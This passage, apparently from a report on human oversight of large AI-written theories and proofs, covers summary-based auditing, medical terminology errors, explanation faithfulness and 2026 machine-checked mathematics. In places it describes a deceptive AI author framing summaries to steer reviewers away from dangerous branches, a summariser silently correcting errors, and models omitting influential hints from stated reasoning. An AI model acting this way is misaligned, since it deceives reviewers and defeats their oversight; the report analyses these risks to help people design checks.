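An ordinary summariser might write that "courses usually total 1,000 to 1,500 milligrams", which is true but gives no sign of drug C. A sound summary gives the ranges, with daily doses from 50 to 500 milligrams and courses of 2 to 30 days. Those ranges allow a total of up to 15,000 milligrams, so the reviewer opens the group and finds C. The ranges would be the same without C, though, and the reviewer would then open the group unnecessarily.

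In this small case a computer could find C by multiplying the numbers in each row. Sound summaries are more useful for questions about the combined effect of many statements. Suppose each of thirty drugs raises blood potassium by up to a stated amount, and the effects add up. Patients could take over a billion combinations, but none can raise potassium by more than the sum of the thirty stated amounts. If that sum is safe, every combination is safe. If it isn't, that may be only because it includes two drugs that no doctor would prescribe together.

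For this to work, each statement in the theory must use named quantities with fixed meanings, and the rule for combining them must provably cover every case. Reviewers must also be able to state the danger in the same quantities. A program can't combine sentences such as "this drug usually suits older patients". Theories written as causal graphs with explicit probabilities, like those Bengio and colleagues want, would be easier to summarise this way than plain prose. But even a sound summary covers only what the theory states. If the theory wrongly gives the dose of C as 50 milligrams a day, the total will come to 1,000 milligrams and look safe.

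Ranges also widen as summaries are combined. A range that covers the doses of every drug in medicine is so wide that it would set off nearly every alarm. Engineers limit this by keeping separate ranges for different kinds of cases. In 2003 a French team that included the Cousots used its program Astrée to prove that the 132,000 lines of flight-control software in the Airbus A340 contained no run-time errors, such as division by zero, and the program raised no false alarms. The team had tailored the analysis to that type of software, and tailoring one to a general theory of medicine would be much harder. Some false alarms would be manageable, though. If 1 percent of the lowest groups in the running example raised one, a computer could list those groups, and a person could read their 10,000 statements in about 170 hours.

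### Summaries of a medical terminology

The closest existing case to a theory of a million statements may be SNOMED CT, a medical terminology used by health services in more than 80 countries. It is written by people and contains mistakes. Its December 2025 edition has over 378,000 concepts and 1.33 million relationships, according to *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026). Each relationship is in effect a short statement, such as "a malignant tumour of the digestive system is a tumour of the digestive system".

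One missing link in a medical terminology can make a search miss most of the relevant patients. In *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* (2024), Hao, Li and colleagues searched the records of about seven million American patients for arthritis of the knee and found 47,552 people. The search would have found 660,907 if SNOMED CT, the terminology they used, had included a link classifying osteoarthritis of the knee as a kind of arthritis of the knee. Yet across that category and all the broader ones above it, weighted by the number of patients, the searches still found 97 percent of the people they should have. Someone who looked only at the broader categories would hardly have noticed the error. A wrong link can add patients who don't belong. One search for disturbed thought content returned 212,681 patients, of whom only eight belonged there.

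For about twenty years, researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology and elsewhere have used summaries to find errors like these. A program puts concepts in the same group if they have the same kinds of relationship and fall under the same heading, then draws a network of the groups. The researchers first built these networks to show the overall structure, and later noticed that concepts in unusual positions were more often wrong. Halper, Perl and colleagues (2017), in *Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies*, survey the results:

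| Part of the terminology | Concepts the network flags | Wrong among flagged | Wrong among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT, specimens | In several groups at once | 55% | 29% |
| SNOMED CT, bleeding | In several groups at once | 39% | 9% |
| Uberon (anatomy) | In several groups at once | 29% | 11% |
| Gene Ontology, biological processes | In several groups at once | 30% | 22% |
| US National Cancer Institute thesaurus, tumours | In several groups at once | 16% | 10% |
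| SNOMED CT, procedures | In very small groups | 15% | 9% |

The flags helped reviewers find more errors per hour, but most errors were in unflagged concepts. About a fifth of the specimen concepts were flagged because they belonged to several groups. Of every 100 flagged concepts, 55 were wrong, compared with about 34 in a random review, but the flagged set contained only about a third of all the errors. Among the tumours, only 225 of 8,166 concepts belonged to several groups, and they accounted for about 4 percent of the errors. Looking at small groups did little to narrow the search there, because 81 percent of the tumour concepts were in small groups.

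In *Outlier concepts auditing methodology for a large family of biomedical ontologies*, Zheng, Min and colleagues (2020) tested the small-group rule by having an expert judge 100 specimen concepts without knowing which came from small groups or what the study was for. She found errors in 22.4 percent of the concepts from groups of up to nine and 5.9 percent of the rest. Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off of nine after seeing the results, because it gave the strongest statistical result, but their original cut-off of ten gives nearly the same figures. Their network was also a weak summary in one respect, because it had 530 groups for 1,696 concepts, and 345 of the groups contained a single concept.

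An older audit, *Detecting Role Errors in the Gene Hierarchy of the NCI Thesaurus*, found errors in 83 percent of the concepts in groups of one or two, and in 15 percent of those in larger groups. But judging by its figures, roughly nine in ten of the concepts were in the small groups, so a reviewer who read only those groups would still have read nearly everything.

Correcting errors doesn't prevent new ones. When the researchers audited the specimen concepts again in 2009, after five years, they found as many wrong concepts as before, though not the same ones. Editors had introduced new errors while fixing old ones and adding concepts. Reviewers may also disagree about what kind of error they have found. One of the 2026 framework's three authors found possible problems in 38 of 58 concepts that Canada had added for CT scans. When all three classified ten of the problems separately, they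 agreed on six.

These results may not carry over to a theory written by an AI. Halper and colleagues describe their rules as guesses about where human editors are likely to make mistakes. An AI could be most reliable on the complicated concepts with many relationships, where people struggle, and make mistakes in an ordinary group.

### Who writes the summary?

The program that draws the SNOMED CT networks follows a fixed rule and anyone can rerun it, whereas a plain-language summary depends on its writer's judgment. The AI that wrote the theory has the most information about it, but it will probably repeat any mistakes it made when it writes the summary.

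A different AI might disagree with the theory, which would be useful if it reported the disagreement. But it might instead correct the theory without saying so. For example, if the theory gives ten times the usual dose of a drug, the AI might write "standard doses apply", and the reader would never learn of the error. Reviewers should therefore ask the summariser to list every unexpected statement in the theory.

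The situation is worse if the theory's author wants to deceive its readers. The author can't exploit a random draw, but if it writes the summary, it influences which branches the reviewers open. It could describe the dangerous branch dully but accurately and make another branch look suspicious. It could also group the statements so that two contradictory ones sit in branches that meet only at the top. Even if every sentence in the summary is true, the chance of finding the error could then fall from 53 percent to almost nothing.

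Reviewers could check a sample of the summaries. Comparing one summary with the ten items below it means reading 11 items, so at a minute each, 300 comparisons would take 55 hours. If all 300 summaries were fair, the rule of three would give 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of the 111,111 summaries were misleading. About 1,100 could still be misleading, and the sample would have only a 0.3 percent chance of including any particular one.

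Starting from the bottom may be more useful. Reviewers can take 100 exceptions they know are vital, without telling the summariser which ones, and read the six summaries above each to see how far up it still appears. That takes ten hours and replaces the assumed 90 percent with a measurement. The result would apply only to exceptions that people already recognise as vital, and a deceptive author might treat those fairly and hide something else.

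Two AIs from different developers could also write separate summaries. If each had a 47 percent chance of losing an exception and their omissions were independent, both would lose it 22 percent of the time. They would probably tend to miss some of the same exceptions, so the real figure would be higher. Reviewers should also open some branches at random, or bring in an opponent to point out the branch that deserves a closer look.

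## What does the explanation of a single answer prove?

Unlike a summary, which condenses the theory, a local explanation works back from one answer to the reasons for it, so reviewers read only what bears on a decision they have to make. If an answer depends on 500 of the million statements, they can read all 500 in a little over eight hours.

People use the word "explanation" for three different things. Suppose the system puts a patient's risk of liver damage from a drug at 12 percent, and a doctor asks why. The system could give a derivation, which lists the statements in its theory from which the 12 percent follows. A program could approximate how the system behaves near this one case by varying the patient's age and dose slightly, and report that age matters most. Or the system could give stated reasoning, such as a paragraph about the patient's age and how the body breaks down the drug.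 The doctor might not be able to tell from the wording which kind of explanation it is.

### When true premises are enough

In ordinary deductive logic, a derivation from true premises proves its conclusion. If every drug in a certain class leaves the body through the kidneys, and this drug belongs to the class, then this drug leaves through the kidneys. A reader who knows that those two premises are true doesn't need to read the theory's other 999,998 statements to accept the conclusion. If another part of the theory implies the opposite, that part contains a mistake. Logicians call this kind of logic monotonic because adding premises never cancels a conclusion that already follows.

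The reader still has to judge the premises, and a valid derivation doesn't show that the theory is consistent, because the same theory might also derive the opposite conclusion from premises that look just as good. But judging two statements is manageable.

Probabilities are different, because one omitted cause can reverse the answer. Suppose an explanation cites two statements from the theory, that a drug seriously harms 1 percent of the patients who take it and that the untreated disease seriously harms 5 percent. A doctor checks both statements, finds them correct and prescribes the drug. But the explanation left out another part of the theory, that the drug harms 40 percent of patients with a rare enzyme deficiency, which this patient has. The doctor made the wrong decision even though everything in the explanation was true.

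The overall figure gives almost no hint of the exception. If one patient in 1,000 has the deficiency, and the drug harms 0.96 percent of everyone else, then

P(harm) = 0.001 × 0.40 + 0.999 × 0.0096 ≈ 0.01

Another fact could reverse the answer again, for example that a supplement can replace the missing enzyme. However many true statements the doctor reads, one more could still change the decision.

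For a patient whose enzymes nobody has tested, 1 percent is a reasonable answer. Whether a reviewer can notice that a deficiency is missing depends on where it was left out. If the patient's records mention it and the system answers 40 percent, but the explanation lists only the overall harm rate, a reviewer can notice that the listed statements lead to 1 percent. If the question, the answer and the explanation all omit the deficiency, they are consistent and the reviewer sees nothing wrong.

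Bengio and colleagues describe a condition under which a probabilistic derivation is complete. If the question states all the direct causes of an effect, the mechanism for that effect is enough to predict it. In symbols, if C gives the values of all the direct causes of harm, and Z is any other fact that is not itself a consequence of the harm, then

P(harm | C, Z) = P(harm | C)

If the mechanism for harm has three inputs, say dose, age and enzyme level, and the doctor supplies all three, nothing elsewhere in the theory can change the answer. Bengio and colleagues add that people rarely supply every input. When some are missing, the inference machine has to average over them.

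A computer could at least list the direct causes that the question didn't specify. In the drug example, the list would include the enzyme level, and the doctor could order a test. The computer could also show the range of answers that the missing facts allow, which here runs from 0.96 to 40 percent. Ranges that wide might be common, and doctors could start to ignore them if one appeared beside every answer. If the theory omits the enzyme, the list will omit it too and still look complete.

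### Asking why, again and again

The Scientist AI design would let people keep asking why each step of an explanation holds, although the intuitive answer would usually stay uninterpretable. They would therefore get reasons to believe the answer, but not a record of how the network arrived at it.

Such questioning is good at finding weak claims. A doctor who doubts the 1 percent figure could ask where it comes from, learn that it rests on a trial with 300 patients, and trust it less. It is worse at finding omissions, because each question starts from something already in the explanation. If the 1 percent figure is correct, the doctor could ask "why?" six times and never learn about the enzyme. A question such as "which patients does this not apply to?" would be more likely to reveal it.

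Bengio and colleagues plan to require "internal coherence" of the explanations, measured by the joint probability of their statements. That should exclude explanations that contradict themselves. But adding a statement can never raise a joint probability, so this measure gives the system no reason to mention an exception. They also suggest training the system to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of its prediction. A common cause would probably be worth the extra length, but the enzyme deficiency might not be, because it only changes the answer from 0.96 to 1 percent when the patient's enzyme level is unknown.

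In the 2026 version of the design, the intermediate statements behind a slower answer can also serve as its explanation. A component that Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer proposes these statements, and the main network estimates how likely each one is to be true. The system can then return its numerical answer with the small sample of statements it used. These statements have a real advantage over reasons that a system makes up afterwards, because they were part of the calculation.

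If the system answers without the Explainer, any reasons requested later played no part in the answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from the organisation where Bengio is developing the design, describes the Explainer as supplying explanations of the system's raw probabilities. That description would fit whether or not the explanations contributed to the answer. Auditors would need a record of whether the system used the Explainer to produce each answer.

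A small sample can easily miss a rare cause. If the Explainer draws twenty possible patient histories in proportion to how common they are, the chance that the deficiency appears at least once is 2 percent. If it draws them in proportion to how much of the harm they account for, the deficiency's share is 4 percent, and that chance rises to 56 percent. The design doesn't specify which rule the Explainer would use, but the second seems clearly better for a guardrail.

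Explaining an answer is even harder when the system averages over competing theories. Suppose a theory with 40 percent of the weight puts a patient's risk at 21 percent, and another with 60 percent of the weight puts it at 6 percent. The system answers with the weighted average, 12 percent. An explanation drawn from only one of the theories would correctly derive 21 or 6 percent, but not 12.

### Approximating the system near one case

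Long before anyone proposed these designs, engineers wanted to explain the outputs of neural networks that had no explicit theory behind them. A common approach is feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the output. Two of the best-known methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the output for the case with the output for a baseline, such as typical training examples or an all-black image, and divide the difference among the inputs.

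*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that feature attribution scores can be useless for predicting how the output would change if an input changed, which is usually what people want to know. The proof covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output for the case being explained and the average output over the baseline. Linearity requires that, when inputs don't interact, each gets the score it would get by itself.

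With only one input, the problem is easy to see, because completeness fixes the score:

score = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

If the risk at a dose of 200 milligrams is 12 percent and the average risk over the baseline doses is 5 percent, the dose gets a score of 7 percentage points. The score is the same whether the risk is still rising with dose at 200 milligrams or has passed its peak and is falling. A doctor who lowered the dose slightly because of this score would reduce the risk in the first case and raise it in the second.

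The theorem extends this to any number of inputs. For any two ways a system might behave near a case, there are systems that behave in each way and get the same score. Any test based only on the score therefore satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Someone who ignores the system and tosses a coin does equally well. This matters in practice. One study of cancer trials had taken scores close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules made no difference to patients' survival, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that the inference is unsafe.

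The result holds when the possible systems are varied enough, as neural networks are, but not for linear models, where attribution works well. It is also a worst-case result, so networks trained on real data might behave better. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They changed inputs directly to see how the output responded, then tried to predict the response from the attribution scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at inputs close to the case, such as measuring the slope, did better on some of the tabular datasets. On the image datasets, no method was much better than guessing.

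These were small networks by current standards. The later *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attribution also fails for some very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but that scores for whole groups of inputs can succeed. The drug and the enzyme deficiency may need a joint score of this kind, because most of the harm to these patients comes from the combination.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the system many times with inputs close to those in the case. They calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to tell whether changing ten inputs by 5 percent moves the output by more than 1 percent. The test would detect such a change more than 90 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm, provided the output can't jump too abruptly. A computer could easily run 20,000 queries for an answer that matters. But people still have to choose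 which inputs to vary, and they would need to include the enzyme level.

### How people read explanations

Even a good explanation helps only if its reader notices what is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using image classifiers they had deliberately made defective. In one set of hand X-rays, they added a hospital's tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty, so the network learned to rely on the tag. Other networks learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background.

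Attribution maps, which highlight the important parts of an image, usually picked out the tag if there was one. But the maps for ordinary images did little to show that the network was defective. The maps also tended to highlight the tag for sound networks that ignored it, and they were poor at revealing the blur even when the researchers knew it was there.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1, "definitely not", to 5, "definitely". Some of them knew that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant cue. The median ratings for the defective classifiers were:

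| What participants saw | Not warned about cues | Warned about cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts, such as stripes | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more hesitant, which is somewhat useful, but only people who had both a warning and the concept scores clearly rejected the defective classifiers. People who saw influential training images gave sound classifiers a 3 as well, so they weren't really distinguishing sound classifiers from defective ones.

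*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and gives more reason to hope that some of these methods can detect unknown cues. All of this work is about images, and a derivation in words may be easier to question than a coloured map. But a doctor who has never heard of the enzyme deficiency would be in much the same position as the people without a warning.

Readers can also miss a large mistake when they can see the whole system. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the formula, which had either two or eight inputs.

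The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. This happened among 1,250 participants and again among 750 others who saw prices closer to those in the rest of the United States. People who saw the two-input formula predicted its output best, so they had understood it, but that didn't help them notice when it was wrong. On ordinary apartments, those who saw all eight inputs made the largest errors of anyone who had the formula's help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the detail overwhelmed them.

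Two changes helped. In one experiment, people estimated every price before seeing the formula, and those who then saw how it worked corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had before. In another, a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula practically disappeared. Reviewers of an AI's theory could easily copy both practices by writing down their own estimate first and having a program flag odd cases, though the program might not flag a patient with a rare enzyme deficiency. Specialists should do better than these participants, who were laypeople doing a short online task, but they would have to read 500 statements, while the participants had at most eight inputs to consider.

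### Does the stated reasoning produce the answer?

Current language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), this text is a derivation of the answer only if the information that determines it passes from the question into the written reasoning, and from there to the answer. If the model can also go straight from the question to the answer, the reasoning may be sensible and fit the answer perfectly without having produced it.

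Researchers have tested whether a model's explanation gives the real reasons for its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt to follow a pattern, such as the right answer always being the first option. The models often followed the pattern and justified their answers without mentioning it. In the same year Tamera Lanham and colleagues interfered with the reasoning itself, using four tests described in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026). They asked for the answer without the reasoning, inserted mistakes into the reasoning, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless filler. If inserting a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the reasoning probably wasn't responsible for it. If rewording alone changes the answer, something other than the argument's content is affecting it.

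Both studies used models that predate reasoning models, which developers train specifically to reason at length. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two reasoning models hints to the answers of test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Those rates are low for a safety tool, although they may be better than before. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three early reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that comparison used only hints that appealed to the user's opinion, on one set of exam questions. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to present systems.

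Hints may also make models look worse than they are, because a model can use a hint without reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two lines of work from 2025 which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. It also cites a 2026 study in which models often kept writing long after settling on an answer. Reviewers could therefore give more weight to stated reasoning on hard problems, such as combining the effects of thirty drugs, than on questions the system could answer immediately. They can tell the two apart by asking the system for the answer without the reasoning.

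*Lie to Me* distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly whether someone reading the reasoning can see what matters in it. A model may appear faithful but omit a key factor, and model families differ sharply in how often this happens. In the drug example, every sentence of the reasoning might describe something that affected the answer without mentioning the enzyme deficiency, which also affected it.

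*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a test that suits single answers. Auditors change the factors that the reasoning presented as decisive and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the system attributes a 12 percent risk mainly to the patient's age of 74, the same patient at 50 should get a much lower number. Auditors could also change something the reasoning never mentioned, such as the enzyme level, and check whether the answer stays the same. As with coherence checks, auditors should keep some versions of this test out of training.

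To run this test on Scientist AI, auditors would have to put the change into the question, as in "suppose this drug harms 10 percent of patients". Editing a statement in the theory file would not change the answer, because the inference machine learned from the theory during training and doesn't look it up for each question. If the theory treats the supposed harm as impossible, the system could return any number.

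The discussion so far assumes that the system is honest. A deceptive system could learn to give reassuring explanations that pass the tests it expects.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* points out that most existing tests judge a response as a whole and don't show which steps mattered. For an answer with 500 supporting statements, a computer could suppose each one false in turn and record how the answer changed. This would take only 500 queries, but it would miss statements that can substitute for each other. If two trials independently support the same dose, supposing either one wrong might change nothing, although the answer would fail if both were wrong. Testing every pair would take 124,750 queries, and every group of three about 20.7 million.

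## What happened in 2026 when machine-written proofs outgrew their readers?

A reviewer of an explanation with 500 supporting statements has to decide whether the answer follows from them. In mathematics, a computer can settle that question, whoever or whatever wrote the argument. In 2026, AI companies relied on such checks to publish proofs that nobody had read in full, including one with about a million lines of code, and mathematicians had to work out how much of these proofs they could believe.

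### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Mathematicians and AI companies commonly use one called Lean. To prove a theorem in Lean, an author has to supply every step. Suppose a proof has established that any number divisible by four is even and that n is divisible by four, and the next step concludes that n is even. Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final decision, checks that "n is divisible by four" matches the rule's condition and that "n is even" is what the rule then allows. If both match, it accepts the step. The kernel applies the same checks to proofs written by AIs and by people. Authors can mark gaps with the word "sorry", and a proof counts as complete when it has no gaps and uses no assumptions beyond a few standard axioms.

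The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar exploited one to publish a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The developers say they fixed it an hour after receiving a report, in an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They warned in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in a second checker. By September they had fixed three more bugs found by AI testing, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). A certificate from Lean is still very strong evidence that a proof's steps are valid, and the main arguments over AI proofs in 2026 were not about whether the steps were valid.

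Lean can't tell whether a theorem is the one its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

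People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If a typing error required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, and Lean would certify the "theorem" at once. Real examples are subtler. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a package of formal statements of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to its notes, a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy its version of the Yang–Mills problem from particle physics, because nothing in the statement ties it to the actual theory.

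*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) separates the validity of a proof from whether its formal statement means what people intended. A computer can check validity, but people still have to judge meaning by reading the statement and every definition it depends on. The statement and those definitions are the proof's audit surface, the part of a machine-made artefact that a person must still read after machines have checked the rest.

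The part of a formal proof that people need to check can be tiny compared with the proof itself. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, while Anthropic's formal proof of it ran to 13 million lines. The Xena post reports that an attempt to check those lines ran out of memory and that the check needed a machine with 96 processor cores.

A formal statement can also be large, because Lean's main library, mathlib, which experts check carefully, still lacks many concepts. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the prize problems, rests on over 10,000 lines of new code. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional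 groups on the list, and thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it. That is reasonable for a complete list, since a wrong definition would probably leave a group out and make the statement false. But a successful proof would not reveal a mistake that made a theorem easier to prove.

### May: five mathematicians rewrite a proof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected the largest possible number to grow only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved this by constructing arrangements with many more pairs.

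On the same day, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked and rewritten for human readers, and traced its main ideas to earlier mathematics. Sawin later worked out an explicit constant, and Gowers indicated that he would recommend the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*. In *A Discovery by Accident?*, vzocca says nine people checked the proof, though some of them may not have written the paper.

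Kallel and El Louadi emphasize the speed. But according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), OpenAI had given several mathematicians early access, so the five probably had more than a day. Still, by the time the public heard of the result, people who understood the problem had read the argument and could explain it.

### August: a small audit surface that few people can read

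On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, most on problems open for decades. Each had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI put the statements in separate short files so that people could read them without the proofs. It also set the project up for an independent checker.

Kallel and El Louadi found that the files held 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. If a theory of one million statements shrank in the same proportion, a reviewer would have about 2,640 left to read, which would take 44 hours at one minute each.

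The statements were harder to read than their length suggests. They contained 218 definitions written by OpenAI's system, often for notions that already have a standard meaning. Many experts have looked at the definitions in mathlib, but these local ones have had no such scrutiny, so a reader must compare each with the usual meaning. A theorem about colouring networks needed 3 local definitions, while the file on arranging points on a sphere had 60. Another file, with 40, concerned a problem that underlies some of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. It included its own version of NP, the standard class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the meaning of its result depends on whether that definition is right.

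OpenAI's records list the project as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI agent reviewed it. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that no human specialist had checked what the statements meant, though they concede that the label doesn't prove nobody had read them. They also acknowledge file size is a crude measure of reading effort.

### The Connes dispute

One of the ten results is a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. A group is an algebraic description of symmetry, and from each group mathematicians can build a larger object called a von Neumann algebra. Connes conjectured that for groups with two special properties, the algebra determines the group. The claimed counterexample, produced by OpenAI's system, consists of different groups that have both properties and the same algebra.

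Within a day a critique appeared claiming that the groups lack one of the properties, the infinite conjugacy class condition. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique, and commentators pointed to an apparent mistake in its group theory. They also questioned the critique's origin, since its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website and the text looked machine-written. By late August at least three independent AI-generated counterexamples to the conjecture, from different laboratories, were in circulation, and some people had decided who was right by asking language models.

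The critique was still circulating on 13 September, when theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted its summary on social media. The critique's author claimed to have traced 37,000 lines of OpenAI's code and to have formal Lean proofs, with no gaps, of two separate failures. If Lean is sound, it can't certify both that certain groups have a property and that they lack it, so the two sides' Lean files must either concern different groups or define the property differently. Someone could find out which by trying to state both results in one file, using the same groups and definitions. If the definitions differ, a specialist would still have to decide which is right.

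It seems a reader could settle the dispute from the formal statement alone, though Kallel and El Louadi think not, because the dispute concerns how OpenAI's system constructed the groups. If the formal theorem asserts that groups with all the required properties exist, and Lean has checked it, the reader needs to check only the definitions, not the construction. There are 22 definitions, in a file of 223 lines. Kallel and El Louadi consider the definition of the disputed property standard. The definition of the other special property, which concerns how a group can act on certain spaces, covers only spaces up to a certain size, in Lean's technical sense. Someone who knows both von Neumann algebras and Lean would need to judge whether that restriction matters.

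Four weeks after the release, no such person had read the file and publicly given a verdict, and nobody appears to have settled the question since. *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, an entry in the widely used online reference work MathWorld, already lists the conjecture as disproved.

### September: a certificate for a different proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite after a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced that such a breakdown can happen. About 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours and produced a 166-page paper and 616,000 lines of Lean. At a minute a line, one person would need about five working years to read the Lean code alone.

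Mathematicians who opened the paper found it hard to learn from. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) noted shortly after the announcement that nobody had publicly claimed to have read all 166 pages. But few mathematicians doubted the result, because the Lean code compiled without errors. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

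A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true without showing that a paper's argument for it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but this product equals −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted.

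Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the paper, Lemma 8.6, limits how sharply a certain function can vary. To control the function's first m derivatives, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input:

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ in Cᵐ ≤ constant × ‖F‖ in Cᵐ⁺⁴

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ in Cᵐ ≤ constant × ‖F‖ in Cᵐ⁺⁵

The Lean version assumes one more derivative than the paper does, so it proves less. The paper sums terms that shrink like the inverse cube of their frequency, while the Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power. The Lean bound on how pressure acts at the edge of a large region also depends on a quantity that the paper's bound does not, and its proof is substantially different.

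Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs. So people can reasonably believe the theorem, but no machine, and perhaps no person, has checked the paper's argument for why it holds.

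Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, and no computer can solve it for every program. The difficulty in translation comes from resolving ambiguity in arbitrary texts, so people can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as Bastounis's team did.

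### October: 722 manuscripts

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45 percent of which included some Lean code. It has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

Some papers came with Lean code that did not check their main result. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13 percent, have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a considerable result but not the conjecture. OpenAI had supplied code to go with each paper but had never claimed that Lean had checked every main result. Some of the code seems to have been unfinished.

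A spot-check would probably find a fault this common. Someone who compared 20 of these papers, chosen at random, with their Lean statements would have about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch. A reader who knows Lean can usually make each comparison quickly, but a month after the release nobody had done this systematically for the whole collection.

### The Yang–Mills proof and its committee

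Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces of physics, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems is to prove that it exists as a rigorous mathematical theory and that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the first part, but did not claim to have proved the second. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), its models had written the proof in ordinary mathematical language by 9 September, and the company then waited for the Lean version, which it finished on 16 October.

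OpenAI gave the 1,147 pages to a committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross, instead of publishing them. The committee decided to check the work before releasing it. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results called for the work to be released immediately.

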